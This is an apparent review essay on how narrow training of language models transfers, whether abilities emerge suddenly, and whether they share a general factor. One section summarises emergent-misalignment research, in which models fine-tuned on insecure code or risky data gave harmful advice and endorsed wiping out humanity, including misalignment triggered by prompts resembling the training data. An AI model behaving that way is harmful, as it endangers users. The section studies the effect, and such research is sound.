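One model's score rose and the other's fell on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Gemma had already received further training and Qwen had not, which may explain part of the difference. Gemma gained only two points on MATH500, so it had learned little mathematics that could carry over. Even so, the experiment shows that mathematics training does not always help with science or always harm tool use.

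It also weakens two results from the earlier Qwen experiment. Instruction following fell by almost seven points under reinforcement learning, whereas Huan and colleagues had found hardly any change. The base model scored 54.3 on the planning test, compared with 10.7 in the earlier experiment, so mathematics training raised its score by about 12 points instead of 55. Both experiments used the same base model, so most of the earlier gain probably came from how the first team posed or scored the test.

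One tool-use question shows how a model can fail without losing the underlying ability. The prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, a kind of salamander. The base model called the right software once, with the right settings, and the grader marked this correct. After mathematics training, the model made the same call but no longer stopped there. It asked for the software's output, invented more of the exchange and repeated its calls, and the grader marked this wrong.

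Imitating a larger Qwen model's solutions did more damage. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests and Qwen on ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen suffered less because its teacher came from the same family and reasoned in a similar way. But both models scored 0.0 on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test on which random guessing would get about half the questions right, which suggests that they no longer gave their answers in the required form. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because the team used a learning rate 50 times as high for it, which means larger changes to the weights at each step.

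Direct practice was more efficient than transfer. Training on 48,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen's CodeContests score by 2.6 points, and adding 5,000 programming problems raised it by another 6.6. This result lends some support to companies that build a practice environment for every skill, although the programming problems also lowered Qwen's scores for tool use and instruction following a little further.

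### Choosing among strategies a model already has

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating problem solving as two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as simplifying the algebra or checking every case, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to pick strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way.

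Suppose a model uses strategy A on 50% of its attempts at a new task, B on 30% and C on 20%. Only B works, and the model always carries it out correctly, so it succeeds 30% of the time. Now suppose we train the model on other problems.

- If the training favours A and B so strongly that C disappears, A and B keep their old proportions. B's share becomes 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3), and success rises to 0.375.
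- If the training favours only A, the model stops using B on the new task, and success falls to 0.
- If the training favours only B, success rises to 1.

In all of these cases, whether the model improves on the new task depends on which of its existing strategies the training problems happened to reward. The model does not learn a new strategy or practise the new task.

The theory predicts these extreme cases when training runs to its limit. Shorter training shifts the shares only partly, and by less when the tasks are less alike. Suppose training makes A four times as likely, relative to B and C, on a training problem, and the new task's similarity to that problem is 0.5. On the new task, A becomes 4^0.5, or 2, times as likely relative to the others. The shares are then in the ratio 1.0 to 0.3 to 0.2, and success falls from 0.30 to 0.3/1.5, or 0.20.

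The same example shows why imitation might cause more forgetting. Suppose both A and B solve every training problem, but the teacher always uses A. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally, so success on the new task rises to 0.375. Imitation trains the model to use only A, so success falls to 0.

This theory can explain how one set of problems could help Qwen and harm Gemma, since the two models tend to use different strategies before training. It is much less useful for predicting such results, because nobody can list a model's strategies in advance or easily measure how similarly the model treats two tasks. Because the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, it shows that transfer can happen without new ones, but not that training never creates any.

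To look for new strategies, Cheng and colleagues gave 240 questions to Qwen before and after its mathematics training and collected 16 responses to each question from each version. They used another language model to sort the responses by method, which they call a route. The trained model used an average of 2.66 routes per question, down from 3.24 before training. But 12.7% of its responses followed a route that the base model had not used in any of its 16 responses to the same question.

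This does not prove that the routes were new to the model. If the base model uses a method 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of not using it in 16 attempts (0.95¹⁶ is about 0.44). At 1% the chance is 85%. One of the team's own examples also suggests that a route missing from the base responses may not be new. On a programming question about finding patterns in text, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves a sorted list. Yet the base model had used binary search in eight of its 16 responses to a different question, so it could already use the method. It would be useful to collect a second set of 16 base responses and count how many follow routes absent from the first set.

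The team also gave the base model and the trained model 1,024 attempts at each question. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, training raised the success rate for a single attempt from about 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 27 of the problems at least once, while the trained model solved 25. Training made the model more reliable on this test but didn't widen the range of problems it could solve. The results differed on other tests, such as BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model seldom gets right. There, training raised the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

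Even a gain like that could come from making rare successes less rare. On one AIME 2025 question about an area, the trained model succeeded in 24 of 1,024 attempts, and the base model never did. But a model with a 0.1% success rate would also have about a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. The distinction between adding an ability and making rare successes more common stops mattering in practice when the successes are rare enough. If a model would find the right method once in a million attempts, few people would say it could already solve the problem, and training that made the method common would have added something valuable.

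If training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers, the largest gains should be on tasks that reward the same strategies. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports this pattern for a small model trained separately on six social games. The two largest gains on games the model had not been trained on were between the two games about haggling over a price. Training on one, named after Craigslist, raised the score on the other from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the other raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on either of two games about dividing goods also raised the score on the other, but by less.

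*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a broader gain in models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. The researchers trained one model by reinforcement learning only on a terminal, where users type commands. Its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 for the terminal, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software projects, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search and from 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to other tools. The researchers attribute this to general knowledge of how environments react and how errors spread. Their explanation is plausible, and advocates of a common core have this kind of shared operation in mind. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which seems too soon for the model to have learned from terminal commands how search engines behave. It probably had that knowledge already and learned to use it when making predictions.

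### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to ordinary programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The training also changed the model's answers on other subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some answers told users to electrocute themselves or advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

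A control model trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a closer comparison. When the requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical with and without this framing, so the model must have been responding to what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote it.

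Other researchers have since produced the effect with very different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions cases that involved training on bad medical advice, and a related one in which training on outdated bird names changed the identity a model seemed to adopt.

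One explanation is that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples brings out a harmful one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers good evidence for this. It identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of harmful data had in common and that was present before any fine-tuning. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as high as 45.4%.

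*Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an argument that the model becomes broadly harmful, rather than learning only to write insecure code, because the broad change is easier to learn. A single shift towards being harmful fits all 6,000 examples, whereas the narrow lesson also requires the model to learn where the harm should stop. According to this argument, the broad solution fits the data with less error, is more stable and draws on something that already had more influence in pretraining.

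Not everyone accepts the persona explanation. Domingues and colleagues describe two alternatives, one based on the intent or context that the data implies and the other on properties of the training process. Each explanation has been studied in separate experiments with different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them fairly against each other.

The rates are also less reliable than they look. In most studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers count answers below a threshold, such as 30, as misaligned. The result changes with the judge, the threshold and the questions, and there may be fewer than ten questions. A confused model can also look malicious. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and left out any item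 from the domain of the fine-tuning. They tested eight models and 13 sets of training data. Models with almost the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no effect.

The misalignment can also be mostly limited to prompts that resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. When the researchers added an instruction that resembled the original coding tasks, the model again gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. Critics add that developers rarely train a model on only one narrow set of harmful examples, and that researchers should mix in ordinary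 data to see what would happen in practice.

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of narrow training with broad effects, but it changes what a model tends to do, not what it is able to do. GPT-4o could already write harmful advice, and fine-tuning on insecure code made it more likely to do so. Changing a tendency may be much easier than building a skill.

### Breadth that came from pretraining

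Every language model in these experiments was already broad from pretraining. The experiments therefore show how narrow training affects a broad learner, but not whether narrow training would have made the learner broad.

By a rough calculation, the mathematics training itself could have taught the model very little. Cheng and colleagues ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.6 million attempts. Each attempt was marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information, so all the marks together contain at most about 205 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. That is far too little to describe how to program, but it could be enough to make a model use some of its existing habits more often.

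The calculation isn't conclusive, because a learner can discover things that nobody tells it. AlphaZero learned superhuman Go from only the rules and the results of its own games. It began with no other knowledge, which makes it a cleaner test of narrow training than any of the language models. The XLand agents also began without knowledge, and they became able to play unfamiliar games, but only after training on hundreds of thousands of different ones. These two cases suggest that much of the ability to play unfamiliar games comes from variety in training, though the comparison is loose because they used different networks and tasks.

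Researchers could run a cleaner test by leaving a subject such as engineering out of a language model's pretraining and checking whether the model could still learn it easily. Training on mathematics alone would be cleaner still, but it could make the model hard to test on other subjects. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system from 2024, included a language model trained from scratch on 100 million computer-generated geometry examples, and the system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. That model had never learned English, so researchers would have to teach it the language before they could usefully ask it about engineering, and the text they used would bring in much of the breadth they were trying to exclude.

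## Whether abilities appear gradually as training grows

A language model gets most of its breadth from pretraining, so researchers study how that breadth develops by tracking what a model learns during pretraining or by comparing models of different sizes. Their results are easy to misread because "gradual" can describe growth in a model's average score, in each of its skills, or in its practical effects.

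Suppose a learner masters 1,000 skills, one a day, and each skill goes from nothing to perfect overnight. Its average score rises by a tenth of a percentage point a day, yet no single skill develops gradually. If a job needs all 1,000 skills, the learner cannot do it until day 1,000. Yudkowsky and Ngo could both accept that the average rises steadily. They disagree about how the learner's separate skills and ways of thinking develop. Christiano's forecast about the economy, by contrast, concerns practical effects.

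### Smooth totals, sudden parts

When developers enlarge a language model or train it on more text, its loss falls very predictably. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large sample of text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how a smooth fall could result from many sudden ones. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in units, or quanta, that a model either has or lacks entirely. A unit might be a fact, or a method such as continuing a numbered list. They also suppose that models learn the most frequently used units first, and that the frequencies follow a power law, so the *k*th most used unit is needed with a probability proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1) for some positive α.

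Suppose each unit cuts the loss from *b* to *a* on the text that uses it. A model with the *n* most common units still has an excess loss of *b* − *a* on all the text that needs any other unit. Adding up the frequencies of the missing units gives

L(n) − a ≈ [(b − a) / (α ζ(α + 1))] × n^(−α)

where L(n) is the average loss and ζ(α + 1) is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. If α is 0.5, the excess loss falls as n^(−0.5), so a model with 400 units has half the excess loss of a model with 100, and it needs 1,600 to halve the excess again. The 400th unit is also eight times as rare as the 100th (4^1.5 = 8). If the model needs the same number of examples of every unit, it therefore needs eight times as much text. Each unit still arrives all at once, but the rare ones affect so little text that nobody can see their arrival in the total.

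Michaud and colleagues built 500 small puzzles to test this. In each puzzle, a network received 100 ones and zeros and had to work out whether three particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly.

This shows that the mechanism works on data designed to suit it. The results on real text are less clear. In the Pythia family of openly published models, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.083 across the six smaller models, though the largest broke the trend. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many weights. The loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest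 that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on several units. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it can attribute a sudden drop to one unit and a smooth decline to many.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) describes its riskiest assumption as the idea that everything a model learns is discrete, and acknowledges that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes instead that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel. In one limiting case, this theory predicts the same exponents for the total loss as the quantization model does, so we can't determine from the total loss alone whether models learn skills suddenly.

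In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and looked at the loss on individual examples rather than only the total. When they grouped examples by how their loss changed during training, the groups matched the positions of the digits. They then split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's weights had moved, and also found a group for carrying. Carrying is the step that let the learner of sums extend its method to numbers of any length, and here the model learned it in a separate event that the overall loss curve had hidden. It is less clear how sudden such events are, because the researchers date a breakthrough by the point where a curve bends most, and even a gently bending curve has such a point.

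### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The best-known claims about sudden jumps come from comparing finished models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On an arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

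The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a vocabulary test called Word in Context, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model of a similar design. Anyone who infers the limits of a design from what current models can't do, as Yudkowsky did in 2021, risks making the same mistake.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most apparent sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer takes 30 steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds on 4% of attempts (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). At 95% per step it succeeds on 21%, and at 99% on 74%. Raising accuracy per step by nine points therefore raises the score by 70 points.

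The same arithmetic makes one of the most striking examples look more gradual. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, these scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Accuracy per digit rose by roughly 19 points per doubling in size between the two smaller models and 13 points per doubling after that, so its growth was slowing while the overall score appeared to rise suddenly.

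Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. The models' scores jumped when only a perfect answer counted, but improved much more smoothly when the researchers counted wrong digits instead. Asking more questions also showed that small models were sometimes right. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the researchers found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that a larger model was "greater than the sum of its parts".

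Berti and colleagues think this goes too far. They note that answering 2724 to 4237 + 5487 gets only one digit wrong but is 7,000 too low, so counting digits may reward answers that merely look right. They also think Schaeffer and colleagues used too strict a test for jumps on BIG-Bench. The test divides the whole range of a model family's scores by the typical change from one model to the next, and counts a jump only if the ratio is above 100. Berti and colleagues' own example, with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has a ratio of only 8.5. They would accept ratios of 20 or more, which would still exclude this example.

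Even if the metric argument is right, a model can still become useful suddenly, because a partly correct answer is often of little use. An engineer can't use a calculation that is right in 29 steps out of 30. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore often the right way to measure what a model is good for, even though it is a poor way to measure what the model is learning. The metric argument also doesn't explain why accuracy per step improves, or guarantee that it improves smoothly.

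### Jumps that survive a better metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights at many points during training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. The same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, which allows partial credit.

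When a model's scores rise across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the cause may be that it has learned the multiple-choice format rather than made a general leap in understanding. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) cite evidence for such format-driven jumps in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. A model that knows some history and law but doesn't yet answer with a valid letter will fail both subjects, and will start to pass both once it learns to. They also took a Qwen model with half a billion weights, reset its last layer at random 80 times, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some copies scored near zero while others scored 25% or more. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so most of the difference between the groups was in knowing how to answer.

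The same experiment shows how much a model's abilities can depend on luck. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size because of the cost, but Zhao and colleagues could train hundreds of tiny ones, each from a different random start. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers.

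Suppose a failed run scores 0%, a successful run scores 80%, and the chance of success is 30% at the smallest model size, 45% at the next and 60% at the largest. The average score rises from 24% to 36% to 48%. But someone who trains one model at each size will most likely see 0%, 0% and 80%, and report a sudden leap. Zhao and colleagues found one real threshold at three layers, below which no model succeeded. Above it, success became likely only gradually, and many models well past the minimum still failed.

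*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports a different kind of threshold, in the share of training text that contains the facts to be learned. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts a model could recall. Models with 410 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a smaller model remembered almost none of them even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

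Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a bag that is too small. It lowers its loss most by storing whatever helps with the most text, so it stores nothing about a rare subject until the model is bigger or the subject is more common. The jump in learning then appears in the loss as well as in exact answers, and there was a similar jump for calculating the slope of a line. A growing model might therefore begin to learn an obscure branch of engineering suddenly, without any change in how it reasons.

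In contrast, Sun and Wang analyzed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp jump on any of 12 tests, according to Berti and colleagues. However, pooling thousands of models with different designs and data would blur a jump that happened at a different size in each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but says that others appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples, and inside the network during a single training run. It is still unclear which of these jumps reflect a real change in how the model works.

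Part of the confusion comes from the word "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers use it both for abilities that appear suddenly and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. An ability can meet either definition without meeting the other. According to Berti and colleagues, the same paper argues that a curve of test scores can't show whether an ability is emergent, and that researchers need to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the new behaviour. Finding such a mechanism would help Yudkowsky's case much more than another jump on a benchmark.

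### Combining skills

A learner with separate skills could still become broadly capable if it can combine them freely. With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion ways to choose four, far more than anyone could practise one by one. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal give a reason to expect language models to learn such combinations. Most passages of text draw on several skills at once, so a model that predicts text better must be getting better at using skills together. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as predicting that competence at combinations grows at the same rate as competence at the individual skills. The theory assumes that passages mix skills more or less at random, which isn't quite true of human writing.

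*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this idea that Arora also helped to devise. The examiner picks several skills at random from a list and asks the model to write a short text on a given topic that uses all of them. For example, a model might have to use a metaphor and a particular form of argument in a sentence or two about gardening. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five, and pairing each set with each of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion tasks. A model can't have seen more than a small fraction of these in training. If it succeeds on most of them, it is probably combining skills that it learned separately, which is how such skills could add up to broad ability.

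The numbers make the test look harder to pass than it is. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) notes that some of the skills overlap a good deal, so one well-chosen sentence may satisfy two requirements. There is no single correct answer, and another language model does the grading. Passing shows only that a model can combine ways of writing, which is quite different from combining fields of knowledge, as an engineer has to.

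Liu and colleagues followed openly published models through pretraining. They tested the models on tasks with definite answers, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form, writing a word in capitals, or doing both to turn "write" into "WRITING". The models reached 80% accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than its parts.

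This fits a gradual build-up from simple skills to complex ones, but the scoring would produce some of that order anyway. A model that is 85% accurate at each of two independent steps gets both right 72% of the time, so it reaches the 80% mark on each step before it does on the combined task. In the other 22 cases, the models reached that mark on the combined task before at least one of its parts, so they may not have been solving it the way the researchers expected.

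In more direct tests, researchers teach a model two skills separately and then ask it to use both. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) does this with a small Llama model that was bad at two kinds of argument from Skill-Mix. The researchers added a new token for each kind, trained each token on 300 examples that never included the other, and then put both tokens in one prompt. According to *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), they report that the skills worked together without further training.

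*When Skills Fail to Compose* itself found the opposite with tasks on digits and records. Models that had learned two operations separately averaged at most 7.6% accuracy when performing them together. When the researchers had the model do one operation, then gave it the result and asked for the other, accuracy was 88.2% to 100%. The models had both skills but couldn't connect them in a single pass. Training on combinations helped mainly with those combinations. In one case, accuracy reached 90.4% on the pairs used in training but only 10.4% when the first operation had been left out of that training.

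These were small models, and each skill was an add-on block of numbers, so the result may not apply to skills that a model learns together in pretraining. Still, it shows that a model can have skills without being able to combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that a model also has to recognise that a task is a combination and match each skill to the right step. That ability to organise other abilities would be useful in every field, so it is a reasonable candidate for part of a common core. Drexler could answer that the two-call result supports his view, because software can pass work from one specialised service to the next without any service understanding the whole task.

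### Trends at the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score, which makes sense only if the abilities they measure tend to rise together. The best score went from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of roughly 8. The rise has been fairly steady since then, at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

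This is good evidence that average ability rises gradually, apart from one change of pace, but little evidence about how individual skills develop. For example, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in the six months to September 2026, while the index stayed close to its trend. A one-point gain on the index also has no fixed practical meaning.

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring practical effect. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's table in that publication shows the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days over the whole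 period since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

In May 2026 METR estimated that the task length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview fails half the time is at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The estimate requires enough tasks that the model fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data, and adding or removing a few tasks can change the result a lot. This measure therefore can't show whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed down.

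A model's horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of finishing, can grow without any new ability. If a model makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of steps, its horizon is 69 steps. At 0.5% the horizon is 138 steps, and at 0.1% it is 693. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. But at a 1% error rate, the model can take only a single step if it has to succeed 99% of the time, so its horizon will overstate how useful it is to many employers. A model that learns to notice and fix its own mistakes can finish longer tasks than these figures suggest, and that could make its horizon jump.

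The next table shows what steady doubling every four months would mean for an eight-hour job, if the model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work.

| Month | Time horizon | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 6% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 25% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 71% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 84% |

Within a year, the employer would see models go from almost never finishing the job to finishing it half the time. That change is much more abrupt than the index suggests, though it still takes far longer than the month or hour that Yudkowsky has warned might separate a mediocre AI researcher from an excellent one. Jobs of different lengths would go through the change at different times, so the effect would be smoother across the whole economy than in any one job.

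## Whether different abilities share a common core

Epoch AI can give each model a single score because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Human test scores show a similar pattern, and psychologists have argued for over a century about why. A common core is one of several possible explanations.

### What the g factor describes

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Pupils' scores in French and English, for example, correlated at 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, contributed to all the scores. The g factor is the statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests.

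The g factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. It also predicts job performance, education and health, and g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. This regularity in the scores is well established. Krakauer distinguishes it from the further claim that one thing in the mind, such as the speed of the brain, causes the regularity, and that claim has not been established.

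Advocates of a common core treat the g factor as only weak evidence for it, because *g* describes differences between people, whereas they want to explain what separates people from chimpanzees. An ability that everyone has to the same degree can't create differences between people. Almost every adult can hold a conversation, so the basic capacity for language contributes little to *g*, however much it matters to the gap between species. These advocates still count *g* as some evidence because they would not expect to see it if general intelligence did not exist.

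### Correlated scores without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different tests could correlate without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small abilities, and people who are good at one are no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on 500 of them, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 500. Any two tests will then share about 250 abilities. If the abilities all vary equally, the correlation between the tests is about 250/500, or 0.5.

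More generally, if one test uses a fraction *p* of the abilities and another uses a fraction *q*, their correlation is about √(*pq*). A single general ability would produce the same correlations if it correlated with the tests at √*p* and √*q*, so we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right. With ten tests that each use half the abilities, the largest statistical component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variation, which is in the range usually found in people. The model also reproduces the agreement between independently designed sets of tests, since the total scores on two sets of 20 such tests would correlate at about 0.95.

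Of the 1,000 abilities, only about one is likely to be used by all ten tests, since the chance for each is 1 in 1,024. There is therefore no common core for a learner to discover. Practising for one test still exercises half of the abilities another test needs, but a learner could pick up these small abilities one at a time, and its breadth would grow gradually.

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a model in which skills need not have any parts in common. In their account, called mutualism, skills help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and reading then teaches the child more words. In a simple version, each skill stops growing at the level

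x_i = K_i + m × (the sum of the other skills' levels)

where K_i is the level skill *i* would reach on its own and *m* is how much each skill helps each of the others. Suppose a person has ten skills, and that the values of K average 1 and are unrelated to each other. The results depend heavily on *m*.

| Help from each other skill (*m*) | Average level each skill reaches | Correlation between any two skills |
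|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.075 | 3.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.92 |

If people had no general ability but each of their skills helped the others develop, tests of many such people would still show a strong general factor. Their skills would correlate because someone with an unusually high limit in one skill would get a little more help in all the others.

This is the closest thing to a formal account of how general intelligence could come from accumulating skills. If *m* is 0.05, a person with only one skill reaches a level of 1 in it. With ten skills the average level is 1.8, with 15 it is 3.3, and with 20 it is 20. With 21 the skills grow without limit, which no real skill does, so the simple version of the model must fail before then. But it shows how a learner could gain skills at a steady pace and still improve suddenly. Ngo and Yudkowsky could each find some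 support for their views in it.

The model assumes that every skill helps every other, which may not be true of machines. On average, the 18 language models that Hu and colleagues examined got worse outside the domains they had practised, so for them *m* would be negative. Van der Maas and colleagues were also trying to explain why people's test scores correlate, and their model doesn't explain why a person who has never seen calculus can learn it.

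### General intelligence in other animals

Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, report that most studies that looked for a general factor within or between groups of primates found one. This suggests that general intelligence doesn't depend on something only humans have. Across species, a combined measure of ability rises with brain size and with how well the animals learn in captivity. High scores on this measure seem to have evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

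Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review such work and conclude that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They warn, however, that researchers still need to check whether the statistical factor really measures intelligence, especially in primates. A bold or hungry animal, for example, may do better on every task simply because it tries harder. They propose several tests that could settle the question.

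Burkart and colleagues also suggest that animals can acquire specialised skills, or modules, in two ways. Some develop automatically, with much the same content in every member of the species. Others, such as human reading, begin as ordinary learning and become automatic with practice, so their content depends on what the individual learned. They think the minds of humans and other vertebrates contain both kinds, in proportions that vary widely between species.

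This supports Heyes's point that an adult's specialised skill need not be inherited, and extends it to other animals. A monkey that is very good at cracking nuts and poor at everything else may have inherited that skill or learned it by general means. Researchers have to watch the skill develop to find out which.

The animal studies also suggest that a general factor isn't enough to produce the breadth of human abilities. Capuchins and macaques score highly for primates, but they don't do engineering. Burkart and colleagues find support for the idea that growing animals need social contact to develop survival skills, which fits the importance of culture in human evolution.

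### What AI test scores have in common

Researchers have recently applied the same statistics to AI, with models in place of human test-takers. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a general factor that explained more of the variation in scores than is usual in humans. They did not call this factor artificial general intelligence, partly because they would expect such intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

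Later studies have found the same with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind scores on ten well-known tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 to check whether tests based on paid work, such as customer service and office tasks, measure something that academic tests do not. The work-based tests did not form a separate factor under the rule he had set in advance.

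| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Reading, writing and subject knowledge |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
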